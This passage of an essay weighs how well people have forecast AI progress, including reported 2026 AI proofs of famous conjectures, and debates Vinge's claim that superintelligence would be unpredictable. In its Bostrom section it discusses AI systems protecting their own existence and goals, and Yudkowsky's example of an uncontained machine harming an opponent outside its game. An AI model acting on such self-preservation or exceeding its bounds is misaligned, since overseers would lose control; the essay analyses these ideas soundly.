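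In 2026 the curve proved too slow. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of more than 300 experts and about 60 superforecasters, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. When the institute surveyed the panel from 20 April 2026, the best model could handle tasks of 1.5 hours with 80 per cent success. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Doubling every seven months gives the same answer:

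1.5 × 2^(8.4 ÷ 7) ≈ 3.4

On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. The seven-month curve did not reach that length until late November. This comparison slightly overstates the curve's error, because the record changes only when METR tests a new model, and the 1.5-hour record was not new in April. Still, a forecaster who expected no change would have been wrong by a factor of two within three weeks.

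The experts also seem to have expected the trend to slow down. Their median date for 8-hour tasks at the same success rate was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. If task length doubled every seven months from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, it would reach 8 hours in the autumn of 2027.

Other forecasts for 2026 also underestimated AI progress. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) discusses predictions its writer made in mid-January. By early March, the one about METR's 50 per cent task length already looked clearly too cautious. By the summer, the prediction that AI could not get a paper into a top mathematics journal was also in doubt.

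The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, had earlier made the opposite mistake. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research within about two years. The group later judged that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at roughly two-thirds of the predicted pace. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, at one point put his median date for an "automated coder" in late 2029. He defines this as an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Three months later he moved the date to mid-2028, partly because of METR's results for newer models, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group's dates were slightly earlier again in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Frequent revision is reasonable when evidence arrives so quickly, but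 a date that moves by more than a year in three months is of little use for planning a decade ahead.

Nobody can yet score the longest forecasts. In the spring of 2026 the median expert on the panel gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute defined this as AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. If it comes, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. According to Murphy and colleagues, the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the leaders of AI companies predict. The panel's short-term forecasts were too low, but that does not show whom to believe about the long term. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views about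 long-term risk.

### What people expected of AI in mathematics

In 2026 AI systems solved a series of famous mathematical problems that people had already made forecasts about. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* dates the first of these to May, when an OpenAI model settled a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Fable 5 disproved the 1939 Jacobian conjecture with a counterexample. It was 216 characters long, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, on fluid flow, in September and released 706 results at once in October.

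On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that it was correct. On 24 November OpenAI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture.

Very few people expected the Riemann hypothesis to be proved so soon, as the forecasts collected in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* show. A week earlier, forecasters on Metaculus still expected a proof in about 2035, and in July they had expected it in the 2040s. Many of them don't keep their forecasts up to date, so the date the crowd really expected was probably somewhat earlier. But Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, said 35 days before the announcement that the problem needed something beyond current AI, "maybe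 2050". When asked for the chance of a proof within 40 days, Claude estimated 0.05 per cent.

A few forecasts were much better. In December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet the mathematician Daniel Litt $200, at even odds, that somebody would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026. In February 2026 a tiny play-money market, Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028*, gave a 20 per cent chance to a proof by a human and an AI together. In July a writer, Myk, predicted the proof for 21 November 2026, the day the checkers confirmed it. But the prediction came from a story in which Gödel's theorem is also overturned the following February, and with enough guesses somebody will get the exact day right, so it is better evidence of luck than of skill.

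People had singled out the Riemann hypothesis long beforehand, so it is harder here than in Fermi's case to defend the forecasters by saying that critics picked out the most embarrassing example. Armstrong and Sotala used it as their example of something whose timing is hard to predict, and Yudkowsky describes it as the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI.

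There was some warning. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026), published in June, tested AI systems on ten problems that had come up in mathematicians' own research. According to Scientific American, at least one system gave an essentially correct answer to six or seven of them, though the systems also produced a great deal of rubbish. In a pilot round in February, the companies' private efforts had done far better than their public models, so outsiders were judging the field by its weaker systems. On 6 October OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step towards the full Riemann hypothesis. Tao gave his date about ten days later. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, had never expected to see even the October result in his lifetime and found the November one "several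 orders of magnitude more shocking".

No one seems to have made comparable forecasts about the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, though specialists were working on it. The conjecture is about polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. It holds that one can always get from one corner to another along a fairly small number of edges. In July, Black and Xue (2026), in *Any Proof of Polynomial Hirsch Must be Completely Incoherent*, studied a version restricted to "coherent" paths, a special class introduced in the 1990s. The title is a pun meaning that any proof would have to use other paths. Four months later, the conjecture turned out to be false.

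### Thousands of conjectures, but which ones?

Tao's date for the Riemann hypothesis was off by about 24 years, but a broader forecast of his came true quickly. In late 2025 he told Live Science, for *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, that within a few years AI would sweep through the literature and solve hundreds or thousands of conjectures, and that "a few of them may actually be quite high-profile ones". OpenAI's 706 results came less than a year later, roughly the number Tao had foreseen, though he had not foreseen which problems would be solved.

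Forecasters also correctly expected the Riemann hypothesis to be proved true rather than false. On Metaculus' *Will the Riemann Hypothesis be proved true*, they gave a 92 per cent chance that it would turn out true if anyone settled it this century. They could be confident because mathematicians had believed it for decades. By contrast, both the date and the result were a surprise when an OpenAI model disproved the exponential time hypothesis in October. Hundreds of papers had relied on this assumption about how long certain logical problems must take to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI asegura que un modelo sin publicar refutó una hipótesis matemática* (2026).

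Small differences in wording also matter when scoring these forecasts. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of these seven problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes. The median expert gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and 20 per cent by 2030. Two of the problems had been solved by November 2026, so those forecasts look much too low.

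But Mayland points out that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognises the solution, at least two years after publication. The institute took seven years to do so for the Poincaré conjecture, the only one of the seven problems that mathematicians had previously solved. Mayland himself gave 2 per cent for 2027, almost entirely because of this rule, and 40 per cent for 2030. "No" will therefore be the right answer for 2027, whatever happened in 2026, and the panel's low numbers may partly reflect how long it expects the institute to take.

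Mayland's 40 per cent was about twice the panel's median, largely because he gave weight to a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Early in 2025 Hassabis had said that his company might be a year and a half away from solving one of the problems. OpenAI was the first to do so, in September 2026, about two months later than Hassabis's estimate. Hassabis knew more than most people about what the leading laboratories were doing, as Groves did about the atomic bomb. But he also had a product to promote, and in 2025 an outsider could not easily tell whether he was well informed or just optimistic.

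### Faster change or less skill?

AI improves quickly, so equally skilled forecasters make larger errors when predicting its performance than they would for a slower technology. Suppose two technologies each improve 1.3 times as fast as their forecasters expected. One forecaster expected performance to double every seven years, and the other every seven months. After three years, actual performance is 9 per cent above the first forecast and nearly three times the second. But both forecasters are equally accurate about dates, because the performance each predicted for year three arrives after 2.3 years.

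Errors in forecast dates therefore give the fairer comparison between AI and slower technology. The table applies the 30 per cent rule from the older studies to six forecasts about AI and mathematics.

| Forecast | Time ahead | Error allowed | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer chess champion (Simon and Newell, 1958) | 10 years | 3 years | 29 years late |
| Over 50% on MATH (Hypermind, 2021) | 3.8 years | 14 months | 3 years early |
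| A Millennium problem solved (Hassabis, early 2025) | 1.5 years | 5 months | About 2 months late |
| Next Millennium problem solved (Metaculus, late 2025) | 6 years | 21 months | 5 years early |
| Riemann hypothesis proved (Tao, October 2026) | 24 years | 7 years | 24 years early |
| Riemann hypothesis proved (Metaculus, November 2026) | 9 years | Under 3 years | About 9 years early |

The fourth row gives the median forecast of 61 forecasters for isinlor's Metaculus question, *Next Millenium Prize Problem solved by AI* (2020). The row counts the September proof as the solution, although the Clay Institute has not yet accepted it.

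Only Hassabis's forecast passes. The speed of change doesn't excuse the others, because the rule already allows for it. On MATH, progress was about four times as fast as the forecasters had expected. But these are well-known forecasts, remembered because they went so wrong or so right, and two of them are about the same event, so we can't infer the usual success rate from one success in six. Mullins found a hit rate of about 35 per cent across hundreds of forecasts, all made at least ten years ahead. Nobody has assembled a similar collection for AI, and most of the scored AI forecasts were made only one to three years ahead. Over such a short period, a single model release can decide whether a forecast succeeds.

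The available evidence does not show that people are worse at forecasting AI than at forecasting other technology. In the one tournament that allows a direct comparison, they were badly wrong about both. Extending a trend has worked about as well for AI as one would expect from older technologies that improved quickly and irregularly. People have been poor at predicting when particular achievements would happen in every field. The errors about AI do differ in direction. In the older studies, events came earlier than forecast about as often as they came later, whereas since 2021, events in AI have mostly come earlier than general forecasters expected. There are exceptions, since Simon and Newell, and later *AI 2027*, predicted too much too soon.

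The forecasters of 2022 failed to correct an error that always went in the same direction, though doing so should have been easy. At least one entrant in that year's tournament cited Steinhardt's first results as a warning not to underestimate progress on MATH, but the superforecasters still gave only a 9.3 per cent chance to the score that AI reached. People can also overcorrect. Mowshowitz reports that in the week after the Riemann proof, traders raised the chance that someone would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 from 5 per cent to over 50. He thought the old price had been too low and the new one was an overreaction.

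## Whether minds smarter than ours would be unpredictable in a new way

Forecasters have misjudged AI in much the same way as other technologies, so their errors do not indicate a new kind of unpredictability. Vinge expected the new kind only once machines had surpassed their makers. If he was right, the objection that technology has always been unpredictable does not address his claim, because the inventions people failed to foresee in the past came from other humans, while future ones would come from minds that no human could follow.

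### Mark Twain and the goldfish

Vinge illustrated the difference with a time-travel example in remarks from about 1997, which appear in More's *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. If someone brought Mark Twain forward to 1997, they could explain to him in a day or two how everything worked, and Vinge thought Twain would love it. A goldfish given the same explanation would remain "permanently clueless".

Vinge's comparison allows that technology was always hard to foresee, since Twain died in 1910 and could not have predicted 1997. But Twain would understand the modern world once he saw it. Vinge was therefore describing a failure to understand, which is different from a failure to predict. A dog, for example, may predict when its owner will come home without understanding anything about her job.

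Vinge gave a reason in 1993 to expect such a large gap. Animals often adapt to new problems no faster than natural selection allows. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can try out actions in their heads first. Vinge thought that machines that could run these trials much faster than we do would be as different from us as we are from other animals.

But he thought that speed alone would not be enough. He called a human-like mind that merely ran faster "weakly superhuman", and doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight even after a thousand years of thinking. "Strong superhumanity" would be a different sort of mind, perhaps one that could copy and merge parts of itself. He admitted that it was hard to say precisely what such a mind would be like.

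The goldfish comparison fits only the strong kind. A human-like mind running a million times faster than ours would do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds. Forecasts about its work would be out of date almost immediately, but people could follow any particular piece of its reasoning afterwards, as Twain could have understood the world of 1997.

Vinge's wording varied with the occasion. In 2003 he told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke that the world after the singularity is "intrinsically unknowable" to people on this side of it. He later told the magazine Reason that events beyond it are as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm". But in his 1998 reply to the critics Hanson had gathered, he claimed only that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than before. He added that he liked to speculate about the world that would follow, usually after admitting that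 he had no business doing so. He also said he thought some scenarios were more likely than others. If he had good reasons for ranking them, he was making predictions by Nielsen's standard.

Vinge made another concession in a 2008 interview, which Orban (2024) published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* after Vinge's death. He still considered himself a stronger believer in the event horizon than most people. But he accepted that the horizon might not matter if people became smarter too. The roboticist Hans Moravec had told him in 1982 that he intended to "ride that curve" and would find it quite clear what was going on. If Moravec was right, only people who did not become smarter would face an event horizon.

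### From "not always" to "never"

The goldfish is only an analogy, but there is also an argument for the event horizon thesis. As steven0461 (2012), in *Event Horizon Thesis*, presents it, the argument runs:

1. If you could always predict what a superintelligence would do, you would be a superintelligence yourself.
2. You are not a superintelligence.
3. So you cannot always predict what one would do.

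Yudkowsky's 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supports the first step with the example of IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves.

The first step has exceptions. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a machine that plays tic-tac-toe perfectly can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy, because the game is simple enough for people to play perfectly too. He adds that this holds only while the machine is confined to the game. If it could reach the internet, it might pay a bystander to punch its opponent. Someone with a copy of Deep Blue could also predict its moves by running the copy, without becoming better at chess. Doing the same with a superintelligence would mean using a second superintelligence to predict the first.

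The argument is sound for a machine acting in the wider world, but it supports only the weak conclusion that you cannot *always* predict a superintelligence. It does not follow that the future would be "absolutely unpredictable", which means that you can *never* predict anything about it. A beginner at chess cannot always tell where Garry Kasparov will move, but can safely predict that he will win.

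### Knowing who will win

Yudkowsky developed this point in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). He imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves, and in any given position he would predict the same move for both, whichever looked best to him. But he expects Kasparov to win, because he knows Kasparov's goal and believes Kasparov can achieve it. Similarly, a visitor being driven to the airport through an unfamiliar city may be unable to predict a single turn and still be confident of arriving.

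Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* makes the example more exact with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, you write down how likely you think each move is. If there are 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, you can give each one 5 per cent. RandomBlue picks its move at random according to your probabilities. Your expectations about the next move are the same for both programs, but you should expect a much harder game against Deep Blue.

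If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something better than you had seen, whereas a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

We can know more about the result of a chess game than about its moves, even though the moves determine the result. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It, accompanies a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares and explains that people cannot work out everything that follows from the rules of chess. Someone who could trace every possible game would not need to know which player is stronger, but for the rest of us this adds information about the result that our guesses about single moves leave out.

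Some readers of *Belief in Intelligence* found all this less remarkable than Yudkowsky did. One said that we know a pinball will end up in the hole even though nobody can calculate its path. Another compared Kasparov to a thermostat set to 20°C. You can predict the room's temperature indefinitely without knowing when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The thermostat is the better comparison, because it adjusts what it does to reach a set result. If such predictions are so ordinary, it is even harder to believe that superintelligence would make them all impossible.

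However, chess makes the outcome unusually easy to predict. Everyone knows Kasparov wants to win, he cannot change the rules, and he has a long record of winning. Even so, "Kasparov wins" covers an enormous number of final positions, and the forecaster has no idea which one will occur. A passenger being driven to the airport knows more, because the driver is heading for a particular place. Someone who knew only that a superintelligence wanted to "improve the world" would know less than either, because they could expect it to succeed and still have hardly any idea what the improved world would be like.

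Yudkowsky also describes a deeper difficulty with agents he calls "strongly" uncontainable, which can win by means that we could not have invented and would not understand even if we glimpsed them in advance. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house would understand running river water over its surfaces, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because they wouldn't know the physics that makes it work. In his view, the twenty-first century is strongly uncontainable from the standpoint of the eleventh.

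This example supports the historical objection more than Vinge's view. If the gap between us and a superintelligence is like the gap between the eleventh century and our own, people have crossed that kind of gap before. The owner of the house could also have learned why the air conditioner works, which puts them in Twain's position rather than the goldfish's.

### Hanson's fog

In 1998 Hanson criticized the goldfish comparison. Vinge seemed to rank all creatures on a single scale of intelligence and to assume that none can understand those far above it. Hanson thought goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of abstract thought. People have language and can reason about almost anything, including minds unlike their own. He observed that even some very stupid computer programs could take in nearly anything people explained in enough detail.

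He accepted that one person can handle only so much complexity, but groups already understand and manage things that no member could alone. The new minds might call for new concepts, but he saw little reason to doubt that someone could explain these to us or that we could develop them ourselves. For example, researchers had learned a lot about quantum computers within a few years of taking them seriously. He therefore saw no wall across the future. Our view of it "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", though new kinds of mind might make the fog somewhat thicker.

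Damien Sullivan gave a more technical version of this reply, arguing that many people can work through any computation step by step, as a general-purpose computer can. A superintelligence would then differ from us as a new computer differs from an old one, rather than as a computer differs from a wristwatch, which can never do more than one job. He allowed that some ideas might have too many parts for human memory to hold.

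The best answer to both of them is that forecasters need to understand things in time. A person working through one step a second would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second's work by a machine that performs 10¹⁵ steps a second. Just reading the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, at one line a second without a break, would take more than six months. A good explanation can be far shorter than the work it explains, and Hanson was relying on this. But someone who understands the work has to provide the explanation, and a forecaster needs it before the event. Twain had a guide, but he still learned about 1997 only by arriving there.

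Hal Finney, another participant, thought that insects cope with us better than the comparison suggests. A butterfly doesn't understand people, but it flies away from large animals, which is a limited but successful prediction. Lice and cockroaches have lived off us for a very long time. Finney concluded that we might predict some simple things about superhuman minds while missing nearly everything about how they think.

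This is a good reply to the claim that nothing would be predictable, but it offers little comfort. Insects acquired their responses through natural selection, over many generations in which those that responded badly died. Finney's examples are also limited to species that coped. In the Orban interview, Vinge mentioned the animals that Stone Age people learned to hunt, which must have found the new predators extraordinarily quick and adaptable. Those animals' expectations of large creatures had been a good guide until people arrived.

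### Bostrom and the builders' values

Bostrom's first objection was to the consequences of total unpredictability. If nobody can know anything about the world after a singularity, nobody can tell which present actions would make it better or worse, so there is no reason to try to influence it. That conclusion isn't evidence that the claim is false, however unwelcome it is, but it does give people a reason to act as if the claim were false. A great deal could depend on their efforts if some effects are foreseeable, and they lose only the effort if none are. Vinge himself thought that people could set the initial conditions of the singularity, though it might not be clear what "the right guiding nudge" was. That advice makes sense only if people can foresee some of the effects of what they do.

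Bostrom then predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He disagreed here with Vinge, who had told Wired that the singularity might explain why we see no sign of other intelligent life, because advanced civilisations might have become too strange for anyone to interact with (interview reproduced in Kelly 2010, *Singular Visionary*). Vinge's explanation is harder to believe the more civilisations there are, since each one would have to become strange in a way that hid it. Bostrom also predicted that if several superintelligences competed, economic reasoning would explain some of their behaviour.

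Bostrom's most ambitious prediction was that the future would settle into one of a fairly small number of end states, each containing as much as possible of whatever the first superintelligence valued. He reasoned that people will create the superintelligence, so they should be able to influence its values, and that it will have the technology to remake the world accordingly. Forecasting the outcome would then mainly require knowing what its builders would want. He recognised that they might accidentally give it the wrong values, but treated this as a serious mistake that they might well avoid.

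Predicting how a machine smarter than us will behave from what its builders want depends heavily on the builders giving it the values they intend and on the machine keeping them. Suppose a forecaster is 80 per cent sure of knowing what the builders will want, 80 per cent sure that, if so, they will manage to build it in, and 80 per cent sure that the machine will then keep those values. The forecaster should be only about 51 per cent sure that all three will hold. That would still be remarkable for a forecast of the distant future, but nobody has shown that 80 per cent is reasonable for any of the three.

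Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on one island. If so, a forecaster cannot infer a machine's goals from its intelligence, but Bostrom described three other ways to predict its behaviour.

| Basis for prediction | What has to be true | How it could fail |
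| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | The builders succeed in giving the machine the goal they intended, and it keeps that goal | They make a mistake, or the goal changes |
| Inheritance | The machine begins as a copy of a human brain and keeps that person's motives | Copying or later improvement corrupts the motives |
| Shared means | The machine's goal is one of the many that the same intermediate steps would serve | Its goal or situation is an exception |

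The first two depend on knowing the machine's history, but the third can work even if we don't know its final goal. Most goals are easier to achieve if the machine continues to exist and pursue them, so Bostrom expects many intelligent agents to protect themselves and their goals. A more intelligent machine is more likely to notice these reasons, so this kind of prediction becomes more reliable as intelligence increases. Arbital gives the related example of someone who finds an alien machine full of superconducting cables and could guess that they carry power efficiently without knowing what the power is for.

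Bostrom also lists exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that others would trust it to keep a bargain, or drop part of a goal that is unlikely ever to matter enough to justify storing it. Some philosophers doubt the general argument, and argue that if an agent's desires were chosen at random, we should not think it more likely than not that the agent would act to preserve itself. But nobody is likely to build a machine with random desires, and one designed to carry out long plans would usually have to keep running to complete them.

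Knowing a machine's values would still leave a lot unknown. Bostrom accepted in 1998 that it might be hard to work out what a universe with as much pleasure as possible would look like, and impossible to imagine living in it. In that sense, he thought, superhuman minds could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, even if we could usefully predict many aspects of their behaviour.

### Nielsen's limits

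Nielsen looked for predictions that would hold whatever a superintelligence wanted. Physicists have good reason to think that no signal can travel faster than light, because such a signal would allow messages to the past. No machine will violate the uncertainty principle of quantum mechanics. Computer scientists have proved that some problems have no efficient solution. One of Nielsen's examples, Succinct Circuit Value, is the problem of finding the output of a logical circuit from a compressed description. Each extra binary digit in the description can double the size of the circuit, so a one-page description may represent a circuit far too large for any computer to evaluate.

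A forecaster who relies on such limits has to separate proven limits from ones that experts merely believe. A theorem establishes that no efficient method on an ordinary computer can solve every case of Nielsen's problem. The exponential time hypothesis was only a widely held belief, and an OpenAI model disproved it. Laws of physics fall between the two. They rest on a great deal of evidence, but a superintelligence might find exceptions to some of them.

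The main weakness of Nielsen's reply is that the limits exclude very little. We can infer from them that nobody will send messages to the past, but not who will govern, how people will live or whether there will be any people. Nielsen was unsure whether anyone could say much about future social, political and economic institutions, and noted how hard they are to forecast even now.

He did suggest that much of human life might remain as predictable as before. Very intelligent beings might not want to dominate our affairs (he observed that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president), or might have little need for the resources people use. But a superintelligence that spread through space, as Bostrom expected, would be much less likely to leave us alone. Which of the two is right depends largely on the superintelligence's goals.

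AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that atomic-scale uncertainties grow until they make the movement of large objects unpredictable, even with unlimited intelligence. A commenter replied that this does not usefully limit what a superintelligence could do. People find ways to cope with unpredictable weather, and expert pinball players keep the ball where it is easiest to control. A powerful machine might therefore make parts of the world easier to predict, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature, but only for people who know what the machine is set to do.

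### Losing the human insiders

These replies refute Vinge's claim that the future is "completely unknowable". His milder claim of 1998 still holds in a narrower form. Until now, when an invention surprised the world, some people already knew about it. Groves, for example, could predict the atomic bomb and could have explained his reasons. No single person understands a whole Boeing 747, but its engineers together do. If superintelligent machines did all the inventing, even the best-informed people would be outsiders to every project.

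Some societies have been through something like this. In 1998 Sullivan mentioned isolated hunter-gatherers who meet an industrial society for the first time. None of them could have predicted what was coming. But they could learn from the newcomers, who were also human, and such an encounter has never happened to all of humanity at once.

Forecasters would also no longer be able to assume that inventors and their customers want roughly what people have always wanted. Sarnoff could foresee radio bringing music into every home partly because he knew what families enjoyed. A superintelligence might have goals nothing like ours, and forecasters would then have to predict its actions without knowing what it was trying to achieve.

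Even without insiders, people could still know a superintelligence's goals. If its builders succeeded in giving it the goals they intended, people would be like the passenger on the way to the airport, who cannot follow the route but has good reason to expect a particular destination. If the builders failed and nobody knew its goals, forecasters could rely only on physical limits and the steps that serve almost any goal. The event horizon thesis is therefore most plausible for the methods a superintelligence would use. Whether it also holds for the results depends more on whether anyone knows the machine's goals than on how intelligent it is.

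## Whether unpredictability can mark a break in technological history

Unpredictability could be a poor way to define a singularity even if superintelligence made the world unpredictable in a way it had never been before. A definition of a moment in history has to help people find that moment.

### What a criterion needs

By a common rule of thumb, a country is in recession when its output has fallen for two quarters in a row. The rule is crude, but economists who apply it to the same figures will get the same answer. The table compares it with a possible test for a singularity, which is whether near-term innovation has become unpredictable.

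| What a criterion needs | Recession | Singularity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A measure | National output | Not specified: perhaps prices, dates, new inventions or their uses |
| A baseline from earlier periods | Output in the previous quarter | Old forecasts, which mostly answered different questions |
| Agreement between observers | Same figures, same answer | Insiders and outsiders can disagree |
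| A threshold | Any fall, twice in a row | Not specified |
| A way to tell during the event | Figures arrive within months | Forecasts have to come due first |

The missing threshold is the biggest problem. Only about a third of ten-year forecasts have passed the 30 per cent rule. If a singularity begins when most near-term forecasts fail, every period that researchers have scored by that rule was a singularity, but none of them was if it begins only when nobody can beat a random guess. A threshold between these extremes could be useful even if it were somewhat arbitrary, as the recession rule is, but somebody would have to choose and defend it.

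Earlier periods give little help in choosing. Fewer than half of the predictions from 1890 to 1940 that Wise assessed were judged correct, and the same was true of Kahn and Wiener's predictions from 1967. This doesn't show that foresight stayed the same, because the questions and scoring rules were different. Nobody has a comparable figure for 1700. Predictability also depends on the observer, since in July 1945 Groves could predict the next month's weapons but almost nobody else could.

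The test is also slow, since nobody can score a five-year forecast until five years have passed. Vinge expected the runaway to be faster than any earlier technical revolution, and thought it might start by accident while researchers were adjusting some settings. He could only guess at what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two) after that". At that speed, even one-year forecasts would be scored too late to help. He suggested some earlier symptoms to watch for, such as machines taking over higher- and higher-level jobs and new ideas spreading ever faster. People can measure these, but they are signs of rapid change rather than unpredictability, and Vinge himself predicted them.

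Kevin Kelly argued in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* that people inside such a transition cannot perceive it and see the discontinuity only when they look back. He imagined a caveman trying to convince his friends that they were all talking. Kelly's claim is too strong, because some people do recognise great changes while they are happening. The French economist Adolphe Blanqui wrote about an "industrial revolution" in 1837, though it had already been going on for decades. In 1998 Vinge listed a singularity that never happens under the same heading as one that "is not recognizable". The two may be alike for planning purposes, but a criterion for a singularity fails if it cannot distinguish them.

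### Has the singularity already happened?

Without an agreed threshold, people can place the singularity at almost any date, and several have placed it in the past. Chislenko said in 1998 that for most people it had already arrived. He expected the future to remain about as confusing to them but to change faster. If he was right, their confusion cannot mark any later event, because it will not increase when the event comes.

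The listener who told Vinge in 1982 that the singularity had happened centuries ago meant a gentle version, in which humanity and its technology gradually merge into something like a single organism. Vinge took this version seriously enough to rank it about equal third among the possibilities in his 1998 message, behind a very fast takeoff and no singularity at all. A historian could look for this gradual merging in the growth of trade, banks and governments without asking whether anyone's forecasts had failed.

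The statistician Cosma Shalizi made a fuller case in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), though he called it a "semi-crank pet notion". He thinks the singularity was the Industrial Revolution and was over by the end of 1918. The first item on his checklist is technology that grows exponentially but unpredictably. The others include a disorienting change in how people live, the conquest of distance, and vast inhuman systems that process information, by which he means markets and bureaucracies. The economic historian Brad DeLong agrees in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* (2013), and dates the real singularity from 1776 to 1914.

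Shalizi's argument barely depends on unpredictability, the first item on his list. The nineteenth century would stand out for the other changes he lists even if forecasters had predicted them all. And if unpredictability were the only item, he would have no reason to end the period in 1918, since forecasters went on making similar mistakes for the rest of the twentieth century.

Someone who defines a singularity by unpredictability could accept all this and say that there have been several singularities. That position is consistent, but the definition would then no longer identify one special moment. It also raises the question of whether unpredictability identifies the right moments in the past.

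### Hunting, farming and industry

Economic growth gives a way to check, because it shows at least two great changes of pace that nobody needs forecasts to find. DeLong had estimated the world's output back to 1 million BC, mostly from its population, since people lived near subsistence for most of that time. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, extended the estimates to 2 million BC and fitted a sum of exponential curves to them:

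output = *A* × 2^(*t*/*T*₁) + *B* × 2^(*t*/*T*₂) + …

Each term doubles in its own fixed time, *T*. A fast-growing term can be too small to notice for thousands of years and then overtake everything else. Hanson's best fit of this kind has four terms. The table's last column is calculated from his doubling times.

| Mode of growth | Doubling time | Largest term from | Growth in 50 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
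| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 0.015% |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 4% |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | 82% |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | Tenfold |

The change from hunting to farming sped up growth by a factor of about 250, and the change from farming to industry by a factor of about 60. But a farmer in 4000 BC who expected the world to be no more productive fifty years later would have been wrong by only about 4 per cent, which is less than harvests vary from year to year. DeLong writes that before 1800 the economy changed little over any century, and that a historian needs about 500 years to see it change. Near-term forecasts would therefore have given almost no sign of the change to farming, the larger of the two. The main exception would be hunters whose land was taken by farmers, since their world could change within a lifetime.

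The test does better on the Industrial Revolution. On Hanson's four-term curve, output more than doubled between 1730 and 1830, whereas extending the farming trend would have given growth of 8 per cent. But the old trend failed because the growth rate was changing, and forecasters could later learn the new rate. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson observes that world output grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003, and that no single technology had much visible effect on the figures. He calls both transitions singularities because growth jumped, and describes them as "seemingly unheralded". People who fail to foresee a change may still be able to predict what happens after it, and premise 1 of the historical objection is about those later predictions.

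Hanson's modes are open to dispute. His curve fits the estimates with an average error of 1.8 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a hyperbola, but it also has more adjustable parameters. Karnofsky points out in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that the speed-up could have been continuous, in which case history may contain no separate modes.

A jump in growth is good evidence that the Industrial Revolution was a break, but poor evidence of when it happened. Hanson prefers another model, which has three modes and lets each transition be sudden or gradual. In that model, farming replaced hunting quite sharply because both needed the same land and workers. The change to industry was slow because industry and farming helped each other, and industry does not overtake the older economy until 2020.

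### Surprise without a break, and a break without surprise

A war can ruin near-term forecasts without changing where technology is going. American factories built more than three million cars in 1941 and almost none in 1943, because they had switched to making weapons. A 1938 forecast of car production in 1943 would have been far too high. By 1949 the factories were making more cars than ever.

Secret projects can also surprise people without marking a break in technological history. In 1918 the German army began shelling Paris from 75 miles away with a gun that could fire 25 miles into the air. This astonished the Parisians but did not start an age of giant guns. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, suggests that such a gun may have been possible for some time but not worth building. The shells were small, the barrel wore out quickly, and the gun could hit nothing smaller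 than a city.

A break can also be predictable. If output began to double every two weeks and economists could still forecast each month's figures to within a few per cent, that would be the greatest break in economic history, but not a singularity by the unpredictability test.

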